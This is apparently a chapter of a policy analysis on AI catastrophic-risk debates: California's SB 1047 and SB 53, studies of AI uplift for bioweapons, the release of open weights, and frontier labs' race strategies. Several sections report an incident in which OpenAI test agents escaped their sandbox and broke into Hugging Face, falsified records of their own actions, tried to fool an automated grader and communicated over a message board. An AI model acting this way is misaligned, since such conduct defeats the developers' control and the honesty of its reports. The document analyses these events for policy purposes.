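In his response, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks, and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises.

Newsom's two criticisms can both be true, since a law can cover harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous small models, but they call for different remedies. If small models are dangerous, the legislature could extend the law to them, though that would burden more of the innovation Newsom wanted to protect. If use matters more than size, the law should regulate uses. That makes sense for a system that screens job applicants, where the danger comes from its decisions. It works less well for general-purpose models, because developers cannot foresee everything people will do with them.

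The Hugging Face intrusion exposed another problem with regulating AI by how it is used. It happened during a test, so a law that applied only once somebody used a model in a hospital or a bank would have missed it. Newsom could not have known about this case in 2024, but SB 1047's supporters had already warned that a model could cause harm before its release.

Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He wanted legislation to rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems and where they were heading, and he asked a group of experts to help provide it.

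### Whether the talk of catastrophe delayed regulation

Opponents used the bill's focus on catastrophe against it. Eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, and some technology executives called them science fiction, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A former OpenAI employee told the site that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. If a bill about ordinary security could have passed in 2024, then the catastrophic framing delayed California's AI policy by about that long. This harm would be unusual because it came from officials who disbelieved the argument.

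SB 53 makes that explanation less convincing. It kept the references to weapons, mass deaths and unsupervised cyberattacks, and explicitly added the danger of a model evading its developer's control. It left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the large penalties. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it. If the framing had been the main obstacle, we would expect him to have vetoed SB 53 too. The burden on companies explains the veto better, though the two bills also differ in timing. By September 2025, Newsom had his experts' report and another year of AI progress to point to.

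There is better evidence that SB 1047 produced the pressure for SB 53. Newsom announced the experts' work the day he vetoed SB 1047. In their June 2025 report, they argued that policymakers can reason about severe harms before anyone has observed them, and recommended more transparency with outside checks. SB 53 had begun that year as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, Senator Scott Wiener used the report to add duties for the largest companies, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. In a later executive order, Newsom also traced the law to the experts he had convened.

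A bill about present harms might not have been easier to pass. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, found that broad consumer-protection bills made little progress across the country that year, while AI safety bills made a comeback. So it is hard to say that the catastrophic framing kept California from having a law sooner. SB 1047's failure left the state without some safeguards, but the legislature might not have passed any bill on the subject without the fear of catastrophe.

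### Laws on present harms in the same two years

If concern about catastrophe displaces work on present harms, California's 2024 and 2025 sessions are a good place to look. The same legislators and governor had to divide their time between both. The governor received 38 AI bills in 2024, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and by the day of the veto he had signed 17 on generative AI within a month. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws the next year, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports. These are the main ones on present harms:

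| Harm | Signed in 2024 | Signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse | SB 926, SB 981, AB 1831, SB 1381 | AB 621 |
| Deceptive election material | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | |
| Copies of performers' voices and faces | AB 1836, AB 2602 | |
| Unlabelled AI content and calls | SB 942, AB 2905 | AB 853 |
| Undisclosed training data and misuse of personal data | AB 2013, AB 1008 | |
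| Health care | SB 1120 on insurers' decisions, AB 3030 on messages to patients | AB 489 on chatbots posing as doctors or nurses |
| Unsafe companion chatbots | | SB 243 |
| AI-written police reports | | SB 524 |
| Price-fixing by algorithm | | AB 325 |
| Companies blaming an autonomous AI for harm | | AB 316 |

In 2024 California's bill about catastrophic risk failed while many bills about present harms became law. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of displacement, in which lawmakers can address only one kind of AI risk and choose the remote one. Nationally, MultiState counted only about a dozen AI safety bills among 1,102 AI-related bills in 2025, compared with 33 broad consumer-protection bills and 320 on deepfakes.

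Displacement is harder to rule out for the bills that failed. The strongest candidate is AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated systems, which the Senate never voted on in 2024. The session ended in the same week that SB 1047 passed. But businesses opposed AB 2930 for their own reasons, and legislators had already narrowed it substantially. In 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of automated systems, saying it was too broad. He also vetoed AB 1064, which would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots, saying it might lead to a total ban on minors using them. He did not give catastrophic risk as a reason for either veto.

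Colorado is a rough comparison because it had no bill like SB 1047. It passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in 2024, but MultiState notes that the state's lawmakers then delayed it. Laws of this kind can evidently be delayed even where no bill on catastrophic risk competes with them.

Newsom also later signed some of the missing protections into law. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that he approved SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

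Counting laws, though, treats a narrow rule on robocalls as equal to a broad law against discrimination, and some laws don't survive. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the 2024 election laws, AB 2655 and AB 2839. Nobody can observe how many protections California would have passed without SB 1047, and the totals can't show how the fight over it affected other bills. It may have used up staff time that would have improved another bill, and it may also have helped other bills by making them look moderate. Interviews with the people who scheduled hearings and negotiated AB 2930 could help settle this.

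### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

The law requires a report for four kinds of incident:

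1. Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

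Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The fourth is arguable. Some agents falsified records of their own actions, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated grader, and the state would have to show that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Snow's reading is defensible, though a stricter official might have read the law differently.

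Critics of long-chain arguments often want policy to respond to observed harm. Late amendments to SB 53 moved the bill in that direction by limiting some categories of reportable incidents to those that had already hurt someone. As a result, the state did not require a report on one of the clearest warnings so far. Near misses are also observed facts, and they are often the least harmful way for a regulator to get evidence.

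No public record shows that OpenAI filed a report anyway. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the state will not start publishing anonymized yearly summaries until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his first bill, would have covered the intrusion. He was running for Congress at the time, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, but he is probably right about the reporting requirement. The bill covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one was injured. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of controls. OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had increased, but that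 would have been harder to argue.

SB 1047 also set a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. If that had counted as an incident under SB 1047, the company would have had to tell the attorney general by 8 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack was over.

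It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The attorney general would have had two days to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop. The bill's central duty to take reasonable care did not apply to models used only for training or reasonable evaluation, as OpenAI's were. The requirement to be able to shut everything down might have been more useful, since OpenAI took until 29 July to find the last version of its research models. Annual audits might have found weaknesses in the sandbox, but the first audit might not have been finished by July.

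### The law after the intrusion

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

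Bonta's main argument is short and depends on what OpenAI knew. He dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack entirely foreseeable, but he also quotes current and former employees' warnings of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control to explain why the case is urgent. Here, the longer argument about loss of control supports stronger controls but does not replace the evidence of ordinary negligence.

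Newsom has returned to some of the ideas he vetoed. In September he signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a system for recognising independent AI auditors and verifiers. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to draft further safety rules, including a "kill switch" for emergencies (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cites AI agents that defeated their developers' security and attempts to use AI to make bioweapons. By 2026 the state could justify these safeguards by pointing to recent events, but it was considering them two years after the legislature first approved similar ones.

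OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also changed its position, and in August it asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, however, told Mission Local that they still thought they had been right to oppose SB 1047, and Khanna said regulation should come from the federal government.

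For now, SB 53 is the main state law on catastrophic AI risk, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the California law's approach as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before choosing stricter rules. It also calls on California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 expert group and now works at Anthropic.

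Federal politicians have tried to stop states from making such rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatens some states' broadband funding. The order exempts areas such as child safety, so it may threaten SB 53 more than it threatens many laws on present harms. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* points out that only Congress has the authority to override state laws. In September 2026 leading AI executives met Trump to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation, but the country still had no comprehensive AI law.

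On 18 November, despite the federal pressure, California announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

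## Bioweapon fears and the release of open-weight models

Both California bills addressed biological weapons, among other dangers. Fear of these weapons also drives a dispute over open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and alter them. The worry is that a terrorist who could not make such a weapon alone might succeed with a capable model's help, and that the developer could do nothing to stop it once the weights were public.

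This route to catastrophe doesn't need an AI with dangerous aims, only a person who has them. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cultist asking a superintelligence for a weapon, and goes through the sceptics' objections one at a time. For policy purposes, the argument has five links:

1. A model supplies useful help.
2. A novice can act on it.
3. A working weapon results.
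4. Somebody releases it.
5. Defences fail to prevent a catastrophe.

The overall probability is a product, as in Carlsmith's calculation, but here researchers can run experiments on the early links instead of guessing.

### Comparing a model with the internet

Safety tests should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Showing that a model answers dangerous questions is weak evidence of marginal risk, because a search engine may lead to the same answers. Suppose 5 in 100 novices can complete some task with the internet alone, and 6 in 100 can with a model as well. The model has added one success per hundred, but somebody who tested only the second group would attribute all six to it. The comparison group needs ordinary internet access because a real attacker would have it. A comparison with people who had no information at all would overstate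 the model's risk by including what they could have learned at a public library.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, used a stricter definition in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies and the risk from weights that are already public. The last condition matters because withholding a new model achieves little if people have already downloaded an equally capable one.

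### Two studies of planning

The research organisation RAND tested whether language models help people plan a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Each of 12 teams of three researchers worked on one of four imaginary scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

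Twelve teams is a very small sample, and who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. An extra team, skilled at bypassing models' safeguards, received the highest score, though the scoring was less thorough. It seems to have succeeded mainly through careful reading of published research.

OpenAI ran a larger study with shorter tasks, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). In sessions of up to five hours, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically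 significant.

Both studies tested the first link and suggest that 2023 models gave planners little help, but they do not show that the models gave none. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample could reveal only very large effects, and Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either study as conclusive. Neither study included laboratory work, so the second link remained untested.

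The first link soon looked stronger. A RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025), *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, used examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users towards such weapons. But a beginner may be unable to follow even good guidance.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on the second link comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on supervised tasks chosen to represent skills that a weapon-maker might need. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google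 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. An industry body for AI companies helped fund the trial but had no authority over the design, and the people assessing the results didn't know who had used a model.

Four people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Even if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with such a low success rate would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting that effect.

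People with models did slightly better on more detailed measures, getting further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A small benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these participants and models. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, those with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

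Novices gained much more when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the critical commentary *Novice Uplift?* puts the novices' accuracy with models at only 17%. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the best help from them.

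One explanation for the gap between the two trials is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Another is that the models in the laboratory trial gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, analyses the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It concentrates on a task that required some decisions on a computer before the practical work began. The original analysis had counted 56 of the people with models as getting past the first of these decisions, but according to the notebooks, only 29 had gone on to make choices that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41% instead of 21%.

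This changes what we can conclude from the trial about the second link. Some novices failed because the first link had failed, and better models can fix that without improving anyone's manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. If all 60 people who began the task had made the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished it instead of 12. This estimate is only illustrative, because the people who chose wrongly may also have been worse at the practical work. Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of this size with the newer models.

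SecureBio's scientists had already warned against relying on inexperience for protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that “tacit knowledge” covers many kinds of know-how, some of them quite basic. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers.

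### Links that experiments cannot reach

No responsible researcher would test whether a novice can produce a working weapon, so the study by Hong and colleagues is only indirect evidence about the third link. They gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and never required them to combine the tasks into a complete project. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials, make everything work together and avoid the police. The low success rate on three separate tasks is therefore some reassurance.

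Terrorists have also rarely used biological weapons, which offers some reassurance. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the median number of deaths was zero. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, including trained scientists, and its biological attacks still failed. But Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure to a poor understanding of the organism the cult used, a problem a good adviser might solve. Almost all of these attacks also happened before such an adviser was available.

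The fourth link depends mainly on how many people would want to cause mass death, which model tests don't measure. The fifth depends on governments and health services. A RAND report of August 2026 proposed nine ways to reduce the risk, which it treats as "potentially catastrophic yet manageable", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Nielsen considers defences such as screening synthetic DNA orders, controlling laboratory equipment and police work to be the sceptics' best reply, but he doubts whether institutions could adapt quickly enough if AI improved suddenly.

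Defences such as early detection and better diagnosis have an advantage over restrictions on models, because they work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. They would also help in a natural pandemic.

### Decisions made before the evidence was complete

In July 2024, NTIA advised the Biden administration, at its request, on open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. NTIA recommended that the government gather evidence, set thresholds for specific risks in advance, and act if a risk crossed its threshold. It noted that closed models usually gain an ability first, which gives officials some time to prepare before open models catch up.

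NTIA's advice was sound, even though one of its factual claims went too far. The agency said that no existing model offered help with such weapons beyond what was already on the internet, which small studies of planning could not establish. But weak evidence was a good reason to leave current models unrestricted while keeping the option to restrict later ones. Richards and colleagues had feared in 2023 that dread of a rogue AI would produce limits on open release, but in this case officials considered the fear of bioweapons and decided against limits. The main weakness was that the government, as NTIA admitted, lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks it was supposed to watch.

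Anthropic made a more cautious choice in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The new limits on the model's answers were narrow, covering help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

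A month later, Active Site began its trial, and Opus 4 was one of the models it gave to novices. The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds and did not include trained biologists. Anthropic could also loosen its safeguards if later evidence showed they were too strict, so making them too strict would have been a fairly minor mistake. OpenAI took the same view in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, saying it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

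A company that hosts its own model can also watch for misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that worried the company, and it blocked them. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic did so voluntarily, with no legal requirement. The cases are another reason to test people other than novices. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses the ability to catch such cases, because it cannot see what people do with a copy on their own computers.

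### How an open developer judges a release

Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, with a detailed risk assessment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially help attackers against defenders or add to the threat already posed by comparable open-weight models. The evidence includes a small planning trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

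Comparing a new model with the best one already public is a reasonable way to decide whether one release makes a difference, but not whether the overall risk is acceptable. Suppose every developer accepts a model that is up to 10% more helpful to an attacker than the best public one. After eight such releases, the help available could more than double. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to release another. Comparing each model with the internet alone, as well as with its rivals, would reveal the gradual increase.

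Reflection AI also trained Beam to refuse harmful requests. In the company's tests, it refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests on average and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Such training can stop a casual user, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent a few hundred dollars making an open model much more helpful with dangerous biology.

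A developer can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot tried this for cyberattacks rather than bioweapons when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

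Removing the data had a real but small effect on the model's hacking ability, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which the model still had to learn. Removing data could work better in biology if the dangerous knowledge is more specialised, but the hacking result doesn't show that it would. The test also measured what the model could do, not how much it helped people. RAND studied that question for hacking in a randomised trial with 157 participants, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

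Leaving material out of a model's training data is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse, because someone who wants the missing knowledge has to find it and train the model on it, rather than just remove the refusal. Reflection AI's filters for Beam mainly removed duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and the company says filters for particular harms will come later. Those filters would do the most good if applied before a release, because adding them to the next model does nothing about copies of Beam.

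### What a restriction would cost

Keeping weights private hinders some of the people trying to prevent an attack. NTIA points out that open models let universities and small organisations study safety without a large company's permission. A hospital or a biodefence laboratory can run one on its own computers and keep its data confidential. A broad restriction would slow or prevent some work on vaccines, detection and model safeguards.

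Companies with closed models offer a partial substitute by giving approved researchers access. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI promises wider access for qualified defenders, and *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes free use of a life-sciences model for selected developers of defensive tools. This may preserve much of the defensive research, but the company decides who qualifies and can change its mind. Researchers who want to criticise the company may find that uncomfortable.

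This is also a small example of how restrictions concentrate power, a problem that grows with broader limits on who may build advanced AI. Reflection AI, which has a commercial interest in open weights, argues that they spread the benefits of AI among many people instead of a few. The argument does not depend on the company's motives. National restrictions would also do less good if developers abroad kept publishing equally capable models, and NTIA thought the success of such restrictions would depend heavily on international agreement.

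However, nobody can recall published weights. If a trial finds something alarming, a developer can withdraw a hosted model that day, but copies of an open model remain in use. This is a reason to learn as much as possible before publication, though it doesn't necessarily rule publication out.

Suppose that delaying publication by six months would cost users $50 million in lost benefits, and that there is a 2% chance that tests in that time would uncover an ability likely to cause $5 billion of harm if the weights were published. If the developer would then keep the weights private, the delay prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. If the chance were only 0.5%, the delay would prevent $25 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs, and the developer should publish now.

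### Whether testing the links helped

Testing the links in the argument improved the choices, but less than it could have, because the most informative results came late. In 2024 the evidence supported monitoring but gave little support to a ban. The laboratory trial then showed that a model's high score on a biology test is a poor guide to what a beginner can do with its help. Restricting a model based on such scores alone would risk losing a useful model for little protection. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, add that many questions in these tests are no longer informative, although models have recently improved on the hard ones that seem more relevant to real danger.

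By splitting up the argument, the new analysis also traced part of the protection to mistakes that newer models have stopped making. Someone who knew only the trial's main result might have concluded that the need for practical skill would keep novices out indefinitely. An estimate of the whole chain's probability would not have shown that part of the protection was temporary, or which safeguard to strengthen.

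Laboratory trials are slow. A team of four spent more than a year on the laboratory trial, according to METR (2026), and its results appeared six months after the last session. Open models can catch up with closed ones in less time than that. *BioTIER* (2026) describes such trials as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, so developers also need quicker tests of the models themselves. METR thinks the shortage of people who can run the trials is a bigger obstacle than the cost. If so, governments could help by keeping a trained team and a laboratory ready.

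They could then test each leading closed model while its developer can still restrict it, using people with some biological training as well as novices. The results would at least sometimes arrive before open models reached the same level. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to limiting open models on a hunch about extinction. A trial showing that a model greatly increases what people can do in a laboratory would give a government a much better reason for limits, one that the people affected could examine.

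## Companies founded to lead and proposals to stop

Joseph Carlsmith, whose six-step calculation put the risk of AI takeover first at 5% and then above 10%, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Nate Soares, who started from much the same premises but put the risk at 77%, works at MIRI, which wants governments to stop Anthropic and its rivals from building superintelligence.

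The case for building goes roughly like this:

1. People can build AI far more capable than themselves, perhaps soon.
2. If it has the wrong aims or falls into the wrong hands, it could kill or permanently disempower humanity.
3. Somebody will build it, because nobody can stop everyone.
4. A careful developer can make it much safer.
5. A careful company at the front of the field lowers the risk by more than its own work raises it.
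6. So careful people should build it, preferably first.

The case for a halt begins in the same way:

1. People can build AI far more capable than themselves, perhaps soon.
2. If it has the wrong aims, it could kill or permanently disempower humanity.
3. Nobody knows how to give it the right aims, and nobody will learn in time, however careful they are.
4. Governments can stop everyone until somebody does know.
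5. Stopping would do less harm than it prevents.
6. So nobody should build it.

The arguments disagree about how much a developer's care can achieve and whether governments can stop everyone. These questions are separate, so people can combine the answers in different ways. Someone who thinks that care helps and that governments can cooperate has a reason to favor slowing down over racing or stopping. Few policies are left to recommend for someone who thinks that care is useless and the race can't be stopped.

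### Why the founders wanted to be in front

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI's founding announcement that December was milder. It said that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI added that safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so it had to be at the cutting edge itself. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

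Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in 2023, the company argued that some dangers appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need access to such models. It said that if AI turned out to be impossible to make safe, the company's job would be to produce the evidence and raise the alarm. Anthropic also warned that research meant to improve safety could speed up dangerous technology.

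Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, retells Anthropic's founding as a "race to the top". Anthropic would develop and publish safeguards and show that a responsible company could succeed, and its rivals would then have to match it. Amodei denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His denial is fair to his stated theory, but a company that wants to influence its rivals this way still has to stay close to the frontier of AI development.

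### Whether fear of extinction sped up the race

This is one of the few cases in which critics can show that decision-makers relied on the long argument. In his email, Altman cited the inevitability of AI as a reason to develop it before Google did, and the companies cite the danger of AI in their own documents as a reason to work at the frontier.

These companies also fairly clearly sped up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google rushed out a competitor within months. Anthropic had trained its first Claude in spring 2022 and held it back for research, but released it in March 2023, when rivals were already on the market. Even safety research contributed. Researchers worried about AI's aims, Amodei among them, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. The method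 helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

We can only guess how much faster. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and several large companies had ordinary commercial reasons to build bigger ones. The boom would probably have come without OpenAI, perhaps a year or two later. Today the prospect of profit alone would keep the race going. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic had been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

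A faster race is not necessarily more dangerous. Suppose that without a careful company, whoever builds superintelligence first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The careful company would have only a 10% chance of causing one if it were first, and it has a 30% chance of being first. Its entry then cuts the overall risk to 17%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry, and hurrying increases every developer's risk by a quarter, the total rises to about 21%, which is worse than if the company had stayed out. If its example also makes rivals more careful, lowering their risk to 15% before the effect of hurrying, the total falls to about 17%.

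In this example the company usually loses the race, so its effect on its rivals matters more than its own good behaviour. The argument for founding it also works only if the danger is moderate. There is hardly any point in getting there first if even the most careful developer would run a 95% risk, and safety is a poor reason to start a company if a careless developer would run a risk of 0.1%.

Amodei says Anthropic influences other companies partly through hiring. It asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says these companies then become much more interested in those practices. The history of safety frameworks fits his account. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. But imitation can also make safety practices worse, and both OpenAI and Anthropic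 later weakened their promises, partly because of competition.

Some newer evidence suggests that Anthropic will slow down for safety. The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment work, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in six weeks. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the reasons, but the delay is better evidence of its willingness to slow down than a published framework.

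### Staying inside or leaving

Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who led the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks this influence has been too weak. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), a letter published on 8 October, he concedes that staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

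Bengio rejects the two usual excuses for racing. One is that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, before China does. The other is that each American company must get there before the others because only it would use the technology morally. He says no country or company is ready to do this safely. In September, he had told the UN Security Council that companies admit to catastrophic risks but describe themselves as locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

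Whether leaving helps depends on the job. If an engineer who finds holes in sandboxes and has the authority to delay a test resigns, the next test is more dangerous unless someone equally stubborn replaces her. A researcher whose work mainly makes a model pleasant enough to sell may be speeding up the race more than improving safety. In his letter, Bengio gives both the same advice. They could join LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop AI that is meant to be safe by design. Canada and Germany have just promised it more than $200 million.

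Insiders can do some things that former employees can't. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of the leading companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for the ability to control the pace of AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. A letter from outsiders would have been easier to ignore. But the staff who noticed OpenAI's agents using a message board in May and June did not get anyone to stop the work.

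Independent assessment is a middle course between leading AI development and stopping it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. Benton was moving to METR, one of the groups that now place assessors inside AI companies. These assessors have some of an employee's access but don't depend on the company for a salary.

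By November, doubts had spread among the people who stayed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

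Anonymous sources can't show how common these views are, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Even so, the report suggests that some insiders who understand the technology want to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep the best models for internal use. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

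### MIRI's case for stopping everyone

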